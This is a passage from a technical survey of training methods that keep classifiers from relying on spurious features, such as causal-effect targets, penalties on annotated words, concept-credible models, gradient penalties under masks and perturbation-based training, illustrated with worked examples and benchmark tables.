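Reweighting and independence penalties are designed to remove a feature's influence completely. This is too strict for a feature like response length, which should have some effect on the prediction. Bansal and Sharma (2023), in *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*, give the example of a rating such as "8/10" in a film review. The rating can mislead a classifier when the rest of the review is negative, but it is useful evidence when the rest is ambiguous. Their method trains the classifier so that a feature changes the prediction by a chosen amount, called the *target effect*.

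### Estimating a word's effect on the label

Let T be 1 if a text contains the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and let X be the rest of the text. The feature's effect on the label is

$$\tau = \mathbb{E}_X\big[P(Y=1 \mid X, \text{do}(T=1)) - P(Y=1 \mid X, \text{do}(T=0))\big]$$

where "do" means that someone edits the text to set T and leaves X alone.

Suppose annotators label 1,600 film reviews, and the word "classic" raises the chance of a positive label by 5 percentage points in any review. Reviewers use the word mostly when they are enthusiastic.

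| Rest of the review | Contains "classic" | Reviews | Positive labels | Model's prediction | Multiplier α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiastic | Yes | 600 | 75% | 62.5% | 4/3 |
| Lukewarm | Yes | 200 | 25% | 62.5% | 4 |
| Enthusiastic | No | 200 | 70% | 32.5% | −4 |
| Lukewarm | No | 600 | 20% | 32.5% | −4/3 |

Overall, 62.5% of the reviews with "classic" are positive, compared with 32.5% of those without it. A model that hasn't learned to recognize enthusiasm uses the word as a substitute and predicts these two rates, so the word shifts its prediction by 30 percentage points instead of 5.

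Estimating the effect from this model's predictions alone would repeat its mistake. Bansal and Sharma therefore add a correction based on the model's errors:

$$\hat\tau = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big[g(X_i,1) - g(X_i,0)\big] + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \alpha(Z_i)\big(Y_i - g(Z_i)\big)$$

Here g is the model's prediction and Z is the whole text. For a review with the word, α is 1 divided by the probability that a review otherwise like it contains the word. For a review without the word, α is −1 divided by the probability that a review otherwise like it lacks the word. In the example, the first term is 0.30, and the model's errors in the four rows are 0.125, −0.375, 0.375 and −0.125. Multiplying each error by its α and averaging over all reviews gives −0.25. Adding this to the first term gives a corrected estimate of 0.05, which is the true effect.

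In real text, some of these probabilities are close to zero. The word "kill" hardly ever appears in a description of a happy event, so dividing by the probability that it does gives very large multipliers. Bansal and Sharma avoid the division by training a network to output α directly. Training minimizes the average of α(Z)² − 2[α(X,1) − α(X,0)], which is lowest when the network outputs the correct multipliers.

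They tested this on online comments, after adding an artificial word with a known effect of 50 points. The word's presence matched another property of the comment 95% of the time. With BERT, their estimator was off by 1.5 points, compared with 17 for the uncorrected estimate and 31 for the version that divides by probabilities.

### Training the classifier towards the target

Once the developer has a target, a program makes a second version of each training text by adding or deleting the word. The training loss then includes a penalty on the gap between the model's effect and the target:

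$$\mathcal{L} + \lambda\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(f(X^j,1) - f(X^j,0) - \tau^j\big)^2$$

where m is the number of controlled features. For "classic", the penalty starts at (0.30 − 0.05)² = 0.0625, before multiplying by λ, and reaches zero when the word shifts the prediction by 5 points. The model can no longer use the word as a substitute for enthusiasm, so it has more to gain from learning to recognize enthusiasm itself.

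The developer can also override the estimate. In CivilComments, a collection of comments labelled for toxicity, Bansal and Sharma estimated that "racist" raises the chance of a toxic label by 15 points, "guys" by 0.1 and "gay" by 22. The word "gay" is not an insult, so the last estimate may reflect the annotators' prejudices. The developer can therefore set τ to zero for "gay", which has the same goal as full invariance to the word. If the developer did the same for "classic", the penalty would start at 0.09 and remain positive even after the model had learned the word's true effect.

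For their main experiments, Bansal and Sharma used the edited texts as extra training examples instead of adding the penalty. This requires changing some labels. In the example, adding "classic" to the 800 reviews without it should make 40 more of them positive, so the program relabels 40 of the 540 negative ones as positive. When it deletes the word from the other 800, it relabels 40 of the 500 positive ones as negative. It picks these reviews at random, so some clearly negative reviews end up labeled positive.

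They trained BERT on comments where "kill" predicted toxicity and on IMDB film reviews where a high rating in the text predicted a positive label. The estimated effects were 16 points for "kill" and 53 for the rating.

| Training method | "Kill", overall | "Kill", worst group | Rating, overall | Rating, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.4% | 5.8% | 89.0% | 5.8% |
| Target set to the estimate | 79.7% | 10.1% | 89.4% | 15.3% |
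| Target set to zero | 78.9% | 11.6% | 89.3% | 33.3% |
| Feature deleted from all texts | 78.4% | 15.2% | 78.7% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO | 73.2% | 44.9% | 82.3% | 55.6% |

Target effects kept overall accuracy high, but the classifiers still got most examples in the worst group wrong. Group DRO is the better choice for a developer who cares mainly about that group.

A single target also can't describe a word like "not", whose effect depends on the words around it. Its average effect could be near zero, and training towards that average would teach the classifier to ignore a word it needs.

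### Penalties based on estimated effects

A developer may have recorded several attributes of each example without knowing which ones are spurious. Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma (2023), in *Causal Effect Regularization*, estimate the effect of every attribute on the label. When they train a neural network, they penalize the gap between the model's effect and the estimate, as Bansal and Sharma do. For a linear classifier, they analyse a simpler penalty on the weights w:

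$$R \sum_i \frac{1}{|\hat\tau_i|}\, \lVert w_i \rVert$$

An attribute with an estimated effect of 0.60 gets a penalty strength of 1.67, and one with an estimated effect of 0.01 gets 100. R sets the overall strength of the penalty.

The estimated effects don't have to be accurate for this to work. Suppose a representation separates one core attribute from one spurious attribute, and the classifier's weight vector must have length 1. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a suitable R, the best classifier uses only the core attribute as long as that attribute has the larger estimated effect. For example, the estimates might be 0.60 for the core attribute and 0.30 for the spurious one, whose true effect is zero. A classifier with a weight of 0.6 on the core attribute and 0.8 on the spurious one then has a penalty of 3.67, compared with 1.67 for the classifier that uses only the core attribute.

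With K core and J spurious attributes, the core-only classifier has a lower total loss than the ordinary one if

$$\max_{k,j}\ \frac{|\hat\tau_j|}{|\hat\tau_k|}\,\eta_{k,j} < \frac{J}{K}$$

where k is a core attribute and j a spurious one. The factor η is the extra weight that the core-only classifier gives to attribute k, divided by the weight that the ordinary classifier gives to attribute j.

The fixed length matters. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, study a version that penalizes squared weights and does not fix the length. In a small example of this version, the label equals the core feature, which has a correlation of 0.9 with a spurious feature. Both features have variance 1, and the penalty strengths are 0.1 divided by the estimated effects.

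| Estimated effect, core | Estimated effect, spurious | Weight on core | Weight on spurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No penalty | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.06 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

The penalty makes the classifier rely on the spurious feature even when the estimates are in the right order, because squared penalties are lower when correlated features share the weight. If the order is reversed, the spurious feature dominates. Hong and colleagues also warn that these penalties can suppress core features and that wrong estimates can make a model rely on shortcuts. They state that the penalty never increases the weight on a spurious feature, but this example contradicts that. Their proof shows that weights shrink along certain combinations of features, which doesn't imply that each feature's weight shrinks.

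Kumar and colleagues tested their method on three datasets: artificial sentences, images of the digits 3 and 4 with rotation as the spurious attribute, and tweets in which the author's race predicted sentiment. They used GPT-3 to rewrite the tweets with different racial cues. On all three datasets, changing the spurious attribute had less effect on their classifier's predicted probabilities than on those of ERM, JTT, IRM and a method that first decides which attributes are spurious. Their classifier's accuracy, averaged over the common and rare groups, was similar to or better than ERM's.

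### When the data do not identify the effect

A causal effect is *identifiable* if the available data determine it. Kumar and colleagues describe two situations where this holds. In the first, the attribute affects the label only through the input, as when annotators see only the text, and the developer can produce inputs with the attribute changed. In the second, the developer has recorded every attribute that affects the label, apart from a core part of the input that is unrelated to the recorded attributes.

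In Kumar and colleagues' artificial sentences, the spurious attribute had no effect on the label but was correlated with another attribute that did. When that other attribute was recorded, the spurious attribute's estimated effect was 0.05 if the two agreed in 90% of examples and 0.15 if they agreed in 99%. When it wasn't recorded, the estimates rose to 0.58 and 0.70. Kumar and colleagues report that their classifier still relied less on the spurious attribute than the alternatives did. But a penalty with a target of 0.70 encourages the model to give the spurious attribute a large effect that it doesn't have, and more data of the same kind would not correct the target.

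Missing combinations are a problem here, as they are for importance weighting. If no lukewarm review contained "classic", the data could not show the word's effect in such a review.

A more basic problem arises in anti-causal data, for which Kumar and colleagues give no guarantee. Editing the bill or the background in a photograph of a duck doesn't change the bird's species. Both features therefore have zero effect on the label, and a developer can't use the effects to decide which one to ignore. Similarly, editing a review doesn't change its label if the label is the star rating that the reviewer chose before writing. A developer could instead ask how annotators would label the edited input, but can't learn this from the original labels.

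Newer estimators still rely on assumptions. *FADO* (2026) trains an estimator on simulated data, where each feature's effect is known. Its estimates for a real dataset depend on how well the simulations match the process that produced the data.

### Penalties based on annotated words

A developer can ask people which features should matter instead of estimating effects. In *Enhancing Model Robustness and Fairness with Causality*, Wang, Shu and Culotta (2021) had two students mark words as causal for sentiment if replacing them would be likely to change the label, and as spurious otherwise. By this test, "interesting" is causal and "Spielberg" is spurious. The students agreed on 96% of the words on average.

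The classifier was a logistic regression with one weight per word. Its loss has separate penalties for the causal words C, the spurious words S and the remaining words R:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big) + \sum_{G \in \{C,\, S,\, R\}} \lambda_G \left(\frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{j \in G} w_j^2\right)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second adds the mean squared weight of each set of words, multiplied by that set's penalty strength λ_G. A small λ_C and a large λ_S penalize weights on causal words less than weights on spurious words. In one example, the weight on "Spielberg" fell from 0.712 to 0.290 and the weight on "interesting" rose from 0.576 to 0.874.

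Wang, Shu and Culotta tested this on film and Kindle book reviews, and on copies that people had edited just enough to reverse the sentiment.

| Training method | Films, original | Films, edited | Books, original | Books, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same penalty on every word | 84.5% | 56.7% | 85.3% | 41.2% |
| Penalty on spurious words only | 83.8% | 63.4% | 85.7% | 54.5% |
| Penalty on all words not marked causal | 84.3% | 70.0% | 85.5% | 64.1% |
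| Edited reviews added to training | 81.8% | 86.9% | 75.2% | 72.0% |

Knowing which words were causal was more useful than knowing which were spurious. This is plausible because the students could list most words that express sentiment, but not every name or topic that might correlate with it. Training on edited reviews gave better results on the edited test sets but worse results on the original ones.

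They also applied the penalties to law school admissions, with test scores and grades marked as causal and gender as spurious. Among applicants who had been admitted, the difference between men's and women's rates of predicted admission fell from 10.2 to 2.3 percentage points, while accuracy barely changed.

*Adaptive-CaRe* (2026) replaces the annotators with a causal graph learned from the data. A neural network has no single weight for each input feature, so the method multiplies each feature's value by the gradient of the output with respect to that feature. It then penalizes the size of this product for features that are non-causal according to the graph. An error in the graph can therefore lead the method to suppress a core feature.

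### Raising a feature's influence

Lowering the penalty on a feature allows a model to use it more, but doesn't reward the model for doing so. Blunk, Penzel and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Debiasing*, add such a reward. They mention a checklist that doctors use to recognize melanoma, a skin cancer. Image classifiers use only some of its features, and a developer might want them to use the others too. The loss for this *feature steering* is

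$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\Big(\sum_{i \in D} \lVert c_i \rVert - \sum_{i \in E} \lVert c_i \rVert\Big)$$

where c_i measures the influence of feature i on the predictions, D contains the features to discourage, and E contains those to encourage.

They tried raising and lowering the influence of three chosen inputs on a regression problem with nine inputs, any six of which contained all the information needed. The method could do both, but the results depended heavily on λ and on how they measured influence. One measure had no upper limit, so the network could keep lowering its loss by producing ever larger outputs. When they used this measure to encourage features with λ = 1, the mean squared error rose from almost zero to 9.4 million. With a bounded measure based on mutual information, the error was 0.005 at the same λ.

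The image experiment only discouraged a feature, so the experiments don't show whether encouraging a core feature helps on images. It used a version of the coloured digits in which colour matched the label 80% of the time in the training data and 50% in the test data, while the digit matched it 75% of the time in both. Discouraging colour raised test accuracy from 58% to 70%.

### Favouring known concepts

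An expert may know only some of the core features. A *concept bottleneck model* first predicts concepts that people have named, such as beak colour, and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. This prevents the model from using core features outside those concepts. In *Learning Concept Credible Models for Mitigating Shortcuts*, Wang, Jabbour and colleagues (2022) let the model learn other features but make it favour the known concepts.

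In their example, the label is Y = C + U, where C is a known concept and U an unknown one. A spurious feature S always equals C in training, so every prediction of the form (1 − t)C + U + tS fits the training data perfectly. Minimizing the sum of squared weights gives t = 0.5, so S gets half of the weight that belongs on C. A concept bottleneck model avoids using S but also can't use U.

The first method trains a model on C and then a second model on what the first does not explain. If U and S are unrelated, the remainder depends only on U, so S does not help the second model predict it. But if they are correlated, the second model may use S as a substitute for U.

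Their second method trains on everything together, with the *EYE penalty*:

$$\lVert \theta_x \rVert_1 + \sqrt{\lVert \theta_x \rVert_1^2 + \lVert \theta_c \rVert_2^2}$$

Here θ_c are the weights on known concepts and θ_x are the weights on all other learned features. In the example, the penalty is 2.41 at t = 0, 3.08 at t = 0.5 and 4.00 at t = 1, so training favours C over S. The model still uses U because the predictions would be worse without it. Wang, Jabbour and colleagues choose the strongest penalty that doesn't significantly lower validation accuracy.

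They tested both methods on photographs of 200 bird species, with image noise as the spurious feature. The noise was correlated with the species in training, and the clean test set had no added noise.

| Model | Accuracy with the correlated noise | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 75.7% | 55.8% |
| Concept bottleneck | 71.6% | 72.8% |
| Concepts and image, no penalty | 76.0% | 69.7% |
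| Two-stage method | 75.6% | 76.0% |
| EYE penalty | 76.0% | 75.2% |

The methods assume that the spurious feature doesn't affect the known concepts, and that it adds no information about the label once those concepts are known. The second assumption failed in a test on chest X-rays, where the label was fluid in the lungs and the spurious feature was the patient's sex. The EYE penalty did better than the other methods in this test, but every method's performance fell as the correlation between sex and the label reversed.

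Hong and colleagues show how the EYE penalty can fail when the second assumption doesn't hold. If S is perfectly correlated with U rather than with C, the penalty treats S and U alike, so the model may use S in place of U.

The known concepts can also be unreliable. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) study models that predict labels accurately from low-quality concepts, which can happen even when the developer fixes the rule that turns concepts into labels. *Debugging Concept Bottlenecks through Intervention* adds that removing an unwanted concept after training doesn't reliably remove the shortcut if the network mixes concepts. For example, a "beak colour" output might also carry information about the background, so favouring it would strengthen the shortcut.

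## Marking the irrelevant parts of each input

A penalty on the word "Spielberg" works because the word is the same input feature in every review. But a given pixel can show different things in different photographs, such as sky in one and a wing in the next, so a developer who wants a bird classifier to ignore the background has to mark the background in each photograph.

A *mask* is a grid the same size as the input, with a 1 at every position that should not affect the prediction and a 0 everywhere else. Each position is a pixel in an image or a word in a text.

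### Penalizing the gradient under the mask

To use a mask in training, a developer needs a measure of how much the marked pixels affect the prediction. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, use the *input gradient*, which gives for every pixel the rate at which the output changes as that pixel changes. Their loss is

$$\sum_{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_n),\, y_n\big) + \lambda_1 \sum_{n}\sum_{d} \left( A_{nd}\, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}} \sum_{k} \log \hat{y}_{nk} \right)^2 + \lambda_2 \sum_i \theta_i^2$$

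The first term is the ordinary loss, which penalizes wrong answers. In the second term, A_nd is the mask's value for pixel d of image n, and ŷ_nk is the predicted probability of class k. This term adds up the squared gradients of the log-probabilities at the marked pixels only. The third term is a common penalty on large parameters.

An image without a mask has A = 0 everywhere and contributes only to the other terms, so a developer can mask only some of the images. The second term doesn't contain the label y, so it could also use unlabelled images that have masks.

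Ross and colleagues also considered rewarding large gradients on the relevant pixels. They decided against it because nobody knows in advance how large those gradients should be, and the gradients should be small when the model is far from changing its answer. Blunk and colleagues later ran into a related problem when they used a measure with no upper limit to encourage a model to use certain features.

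### The penalty in the bird example

A logistic model with two inputs shows what the second term does. Let the shape x_s and the background x_b each be +1 if they point to "waterbird" and −1 if they point to "landbird", and let p be the predicted probability of a waterbird, with log-odds w_s x_s + w_b x_b. The mask marks the background. The sum inside the penalty is then log p + log(1 − p), and its gradient with respect to the background is

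$$(1-p)\,w_b - p\,w_b = (1 - 2p)\,w_b$$

Each image therefore adds λ₁(1 − 2p)²w_b² to the loss. ERM gives the model weights of 2.20 for shape and 2.94 for background. When both cues indicate "waterbird", p is 0.994 and the penalty before multiplying by λ₁ is 8.5. When they disagree, the model gives the background's label a probability of 0.68, and the penalty falls to 1.1.

With λ₁ = 1 and no penalty on large parameters, the total loss is lowest when the background's weight is about 0.12 and the shape's is about 2.1. The model then follows the shape whenever the cues disagree. The background's weight doesn't reach zero because, when the weight is very small, the squared penalty is smaller than the gain in accuracy.

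The formula contains only the marked weight, but p depends on both weights. The model can also lower the penalty by making less confident predictions, so the penalty slightly affects the shape's weight until the background's weight reaches zero.

The penalty also vanishes at p = 0.5, even though a small change to the background would determine the predicted class there. The gradient of the probability itself, p(1 − p)w_b, is instead largest there. At the ERM weights, it is 0.64 when the cues disagree and 0.02 when they agree. Ross and colleagues report that penalizing the log-probabilities worked best in practice.

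Choosing λ₁ is hard because the validation data usually contain the same shortcut as the training data, so a model that relies on it will look accurate. Ross and colleagues advise raising λ₁ until the first two terms have similar sizes. In their test, being wrong by a factor of ten made little difference, but a much larger λ₁ made the ordinary loss negligible, so the model did no better than guessing.

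### Experiments with known shortcuts

Their simplest experiment used images of 5 × 5 pixels in four colours. In one class, the four corners had the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. Either rule was enough to classify every image, but a small network learned the corner rule every time they trained it.

With the corners masked, the network learned the other rule. This took masks on about 1,000 images, or 5% of the dataset, but 50 were enough when every training batch included some masked images.

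They then tested two datasets in which the shortcut fails at test time:

- **Decoy MNIST** consists of handwritten digits with a small grey square in a random corner. In training, the shade of grey reveals the digit, and in the test set it is random. An ordinary network was 99.6% accurate in training and 55% accurate on the test set. With the squares masked, its test accuracy was about the same as on digits without squares, which was 96%.
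- **Iris-Cancer** joins measurements of flowers to measurements of tumours, so that the type of flower also predicts the type of tumour. An ordinary network's accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when the test set lacked the flower measurements. With those measurements masked in training, its accuracy was almost the same with and without them.

In all of these experiments, the spurious feature occupied a few known positions and the core feature was elsewhere, which is the easiest case for a mask.

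### Looking for other rules without masks

Ross and colleagues also suggest a procedure for developers who don't know what to mask. The developer trains an ordinary model and marks, in each image, the pixels whose gradient is at least 67% as large as the largest one. They then train a second model with those pixels masked, which pushes it towards a different rule. They train a third with the marked pixels from both earlier models masked, and continue until accuracy falls or the gradients stop changing. An expert then inspects the models and picks the one with the best reasons for its predictions.

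On the small colour images, the first model used the corners and the second used the top row. The third had no good rule left, and its gradients were noisy. On Decoy MNIST, the second model already matched the accuracy of a network trained on digits without squares, though in some cases the last models began to use the squares again. On newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity, training accuracy mostly stayed high but test accuracy was unstable.

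The procedure is consistent with the impossibility theorem, because it produces several candidate rules and leaves the choice to someone who knows the task. It is useful when an expert can recognize a bad rule but couldn't have predicted it.

### How a constraint can save labels

A mask can also reduce the number of labelled examples that a model needs. On the small colour images, a network needed almost 10,000 examples to reach 95% accuracy without a mask, but fewer than 100 when everything except the corners was masked. Masking only the corners had the opposite effect on small datasets, perhaps because the top-row rule is harder to learn, since three different colours can occur in 24 ways and four equal corners in only 4.

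Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, explain such savings by studying the set of models that satisfy a constraint on the gradient. They measure this set's flexibility by its *Rademacher complexity* R_n, which is how well, on average, the best-fitting model in the set can match n random labels. A very flexible set can also fit chance patterns in the training data.

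Let H_τ be the set of models that violate the constraint by at most τ on average, and let h*_τ be the most accurate model in that set. If a trained model h has the lowest training error among those that satisfy the constraint on k examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ

$$\text{err}(h) \le \text{err}(h^*_{\tau-\varepsilon}) + 2R_n(H_{\tau+\varepsilon}) + 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2n}}$$

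The margin ε accounts for checking the constraint on only k examples. A stricter constraint lowers the second term because fewer models satisfy it, but it may raise the first term by excluding good models.

A linear model illustrates how masks reduce the number of labels needed. Its gradient equals its weights at every input, so masking a pixel forces its weight to zero. Suppose each input has length 1, with its squared length spread evenly over the pixels on average, and the weight vector has length at most B. Without masks, R_n is at most B/√n. If every mask covers the same three quarters of the pixels, the unmasked part of the input has an average squared length of 1/4 and the bound falls to B/(2√n), so a quarter as many labels give the same bound as training without masks.

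Pukdee and colleagues prove a similar result for weights that must lie within an angle τ of a known vector. When there are many inputs, this constraint multiplies the limit by about sin τ, so an angle of 30 degrees also halves it.

The limit for a network with two layers and m hidden units assumes that the developer knows the gradient of a reference network to within τ almost everywhere. It improves on the standard limit only if τ is below 2B/(3m), where B here limits the total size of the output weights. With 100 units and B = 10, this threshold is 0.067. A mask provides much less information than the limit requires, because it doesn't specify the gradient at the unmarked pixels.

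Error in the theorem is also measured on data like the training data. In the bird example, masking the background excludes the 95% accurate rule and leaves the 90% accurate one, which is an increase in error by that measure. The theorem explains how a constraint reduces the number of labels needed, but it doesn't cover what happens when the backgrounds change.

Pukdee and colleagues also found that the training gradients for a penalty on input gradients took 2.5 times as long to compute as those for the ordinary loss. They propose alternating between two models, one that satisfies the constraint and one trained on both the labels and the first model's predictions on unlabelled data. On two text datasets, with constraints taken from keyword rules such as "delicious" for a positive review, this method was more accurate than the direct penalty in most settings. In tests with artificial data,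 networks trained with the direct penalty also satisfied the constraint less well on new examples.

### A zero gradient can hide a shortcut

A model can satisfy the constraint on the training examples and violate it elsewhere because a gradient describes only the effect of very small changes. Suppose b is the blueness of the background on a scale from 0 to 1, with land scenes near 0.2 and water scenes near 0.8. A classifier could add the following to its log-odds:

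$$2.94 \cdot \tanh\big(50\,(b - 0.5)\big)$$

This is −2.94 for land and +2.94 for water, as in the ERM model. But the function is flat around 0.2 and 0.8 and rises only near 0.5, where there are no training images. Its gradient is below one billionth on every training image, so the penalty is almost zero even though the classifier relies on the background as much as before.

In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) found this behaviour in a small network with one relevant and one irrelevant input. After training with the gradient penalty, the boundary between the classes was parallel to the irrelevant axis near each training point but curved overall, so the irrelevant input still affected some predictions. A strong penalty on large parameters straightened the boundary. They also proved a related result for Gaussian processes, a method of fitting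 smooth curves. Even if the gradient for the irrelevant input is zero at every training point, the fitted function can still vary with that input elsewhere unless the function is very smooth.

A penalty on large parameters discourages sudden jumps like the one at b = 0.5. But it applies to the whole network, so it also limits how sharply the classifier can respond to the bird.

Later experiments suggest that this third term of the loss, the parameter penalty, may account for much of the older methods' success in earlier studies. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, varied the share of Decoy MNIST images that had masks while keeping the parameter penalty fixed. The older methods' accuracy didn't vary with this share, but it fell quickly when they changed the penalty.

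### Training on changes to the masked region

If a classifier ignores the background, large changes to the background should not affect its predictions either. Heo and colleagues therefore train on altered images, using the loss

$$\sum_{n} \Big\{ \ell\big(f_\theta(x_n),\, y_n\big) + \alpha \max_{\lVert \epsilon \rVert_\infty \le \kappa} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_n + \epsilon \odot m_n),\, y_n\big) \Big\}$$

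Here m_n is the mask, and ⊙ multiplies it by the change ε pixel by pixel, so only masked pixels change. No pixel may change by more than κ. The second term is the highest loss that a change within that limit can produce, and α sets its weight.

If κ is large enough, this loss penalizes the jump at b = 0.5. Raising b by 0.6 turns a land background into a water background, which increases the classifier's loss on landbirds. With κ = 0.1, no change reaches the jump, so the problem remains.

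Finding the most harmful change exactly is too hard for a real network, so Heo and colleagues try three approximations. The first averages the loss over random noise in the masked region. The second searches for a harmful change in several gradient steps, as researchers do to fool a classifier. The third, *interval bound propagation*, gives every masked pixel a range of values and calculates the resulting ranges layer by layer. The output's range always includes the worst case, but it becomes too wide to be useful in large networks.

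They tested the methods on three image datasets:

- **Digits with a coloured half.** One half of each image shows a digit and the other half a colour that reveals the label in training. In the test set, the colour matches a different label.
- **Plant leaves.** The label is whether a leaf is diseased, and the mask covers the laboratory background. The test images have a uniform background.
- **Skin lesions (ISIC).** The label is whether a lesion is cancerous. About half of the harmless lesions have a coloured patch next to them, and the mask covers the patch.

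The table shows worst-group accuracy. For the digits and leaves, the groups are simply the labels.

| Training method | Digits | Leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| Group DRO | 28.1% | 58.0% | 58.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| Random noise | 19.5% | 64.5% | 55.2% |
| Searched changes | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| Interval bounds | 47.6% | 73.8% | 64.2% |
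| Searched changes and gradient penalty | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |
| Interval bounds and gradient penalty | 95.0% | 80.1% | 65.2% |

Searching for harmful changes did clearly better than the gradient penalty on the leaves and lesions. Neither approach worked well alone on the digits, but combining them almost solved the task.

Heo and colleagues attribute the digit results to the number of irrelevant pixels. In a linear example, D irrelevant inputs all equal the label, and one relevant input equals the label plus noise with variance 1/K. Training with random changes to the irrelevant inputs gives the relevant input a weight of K/(K + D). For K = 10, this weight is 0.91 with one irrelevant input and 0.10 with 90. Independent changes to many pixels average out, so the model can still rely on those pixels together. The gradient penalty doesn't sample or search for changes, which may be why it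 avoids this problem.

For the skin lesions, the worst-group figures don't show that the gradient penalty missed many more cancers than ERM did. ERM correctly identified 79.6% of the cancers and 55.9% of the harmless lesions without a patch, while the gradient penalty identified 63.2% and 67.1%. Searched changes with the gradient penalty gave 70.4% and 69.6%. A hospital might reasonably prefer the ERM model if missed cancers are much worse than false alarms.

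### Limiting the gradient across the masked region

Ghitu and colleagues combine the two ideas in one penalty. They look for the change to the masked region that produces the largest gradient there, and penalize that gradient:

$$\ell\big(f_\theta(x),\, y\big) + \lambda \max_{\lVert \xi \rVert \le \epsilon} \big\lVert m \odot \nabla_x f_\theta(x + m \odot \xi) \big\rVert$$

In the blueness example, the gradient is almost zero at 0.2 but 147 at 0.5, so the penalty is very large if ε is at least 0.3. If the gradient stays at or below δ when the masked region changes by up to ε, the output changes by at most δε. The paper derives a weaker limit, δε(1 + ε/2), by assuming that a limit on the gradient also limits how fast the gradient changes. This assumption doesn't hold in general, but the simpler limit doesn't need it.

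They again use random samples, a search and interval bounds to approximate the maximum. As written in the paper, these approximations measure how far the gradient moves from its value at x. This distance is always zero for a linear model, so a developer who implements the approximations should also penalize the size of the gradient, as in the formula above.

The next table gives worst-group accuracy for the 2025 experiments. Decoy MNIST here has small patches in the corners, as in the 2017 version, and Decoy DERM adds similar patches to pictures of skin lesions.

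| Training method | Decoy MNIST | Decoy DERM | Skin lesions (ISIC) | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 22.4% | 48.4% | 51.7% | 52.5% |
| Gradient penalty (2017) | 85.4% | 68.3% | 63.0% | 64.8% |
| Interval bounds and gradient penalty (2023) | 88.1% | 70.1% | 70.9% | 76.0% |
| New penalty, random samples | 88.9% | 69.5% | 78.2% | 66.5% |
| New penalty, search | 89.5% | 70.5% | 66.7% | 79.2% |
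| New penalty, interval bounds | 94.7% | 78.1% | 71.5% | 82.3% |

The version with interval bounds beat the 2023 method on all four datasets. Its lead on the skin lesions was less than one point, and its results there varied by about nine points between runs. The other two versions each fell below the 2023 method on at least one dataset. Random sampling was best on the skin lesions but very unstable on the leaves, with a standard deviation of 29 points.

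The accuracy of the version with interval bounds dropped rapidly when Ghitu and colleagues changed the number of layers, and they didn't report its accuracy for their largest networks. For text they used the search, which replaces marked words with other spurious words. They put "spielberg" at the start of every positive film review in training and "jonah" at the start of every negative one, then inserted one of the two at random in the test reviews. BERT's worst-group accuracy was 0.1% with ERM, 64.7% with the gradient penalty and 83.0% with the search.

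### When masks are few or wrong

On Decoy MNIST, the version with interval bounds kept its accuracy when most of the masks were missing, and failed only when there were none. The older methods got much worse as the number of masks fell. However, Ghitu and colleagues reduced the parameter penalty along with the number of masks. The older methods depend heavily on that penalty, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much they need the masks.

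Errors in the masks mattered more. Masks that were too large hurt the most, because they covered part of the core feature. Masks shifted slightly to one side also hurt, but masks that were too small had little effect. A developer with limited time should therefore mask fewer images more carefully and leave doubtful pixels unmarked.

### Where masks come from

Drawing a mask by hand for every image is slow, which Heo and colleagues name as a limitation of their approach, but a rough outline may be enough. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023) found that a small number of coarse boxes around the object can be about as effective as guidance from language. A program can also draw the masks if the spurious feature is easy to recognize, like the bright patches next to skin lesions, or if an existing model can separate objects from backgrounds. Developers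 can also create new training examples by replacing the masked region.

Singla and Feizi reduced the work for a much larger dataset, Salient ImageNet, by asking people to judge the internal features of a trained network instead of individual images. A feature is a number inside the network that becomes large when a certain pattern appears, and an activation map shows where in the image the pattern is. Annotators looked at the images that gave a feature its highest values and decided whether the feature was core or spurious for the class. The activation maps provide masks for other images of the same class, so one judgment covers many images.

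The result has masks for 52,521 images in 232 classes. It can include only patterns that the network already represents, and its masks are only as precise as the activation maps.

Researchers use this dataset to measure *relative core sensitivity*, which compares how much a model reacts to noise in the core region with how much it reacts to noise in the spurious region. A higher score means the model relies less on the spurious region. On six of the classes, Heo and colleagues raised the score from 47.9 with ERM to 65.0 by combining changes found by search with the gradient penalty, but accuracy fell from 96.4% to 94.6%. Ghitu and colleagues combined the new penalty with a search and raised the score from 48.5 to 68.5 with no loss of accuracy.

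### Masks from a description of the task

A developer who can name the relevant object may not need to mark anything. In *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification*, Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) generate masks with CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images to measure how well a text matches an image. They give it the phrases "an image of a bird" and "a photo of a bird" and calculate which regions of each picture contribute to the match. The result is a map A with values from 0 to 1, and they use 1 − A as a soft mask in a version of the gradient penalty. CLIP isn't needed once the classifier is trained.

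They tested this on Waterbirds and on a harder version in which every training image shows either a waterbird on water or a landbird on land.

| Method | Waterbirds, average over groups | Waterbirds, worst group | Harder version, average over groups | Harder version, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP alone | 73.2% | 43.5% | 73.2% | 43.5% |
| ERM | 86.9% | 73.1% | 69.8% | 34.3% |
| Masks from CLIP | 89.1% | 76.5% | 79.7% | 56.7% |

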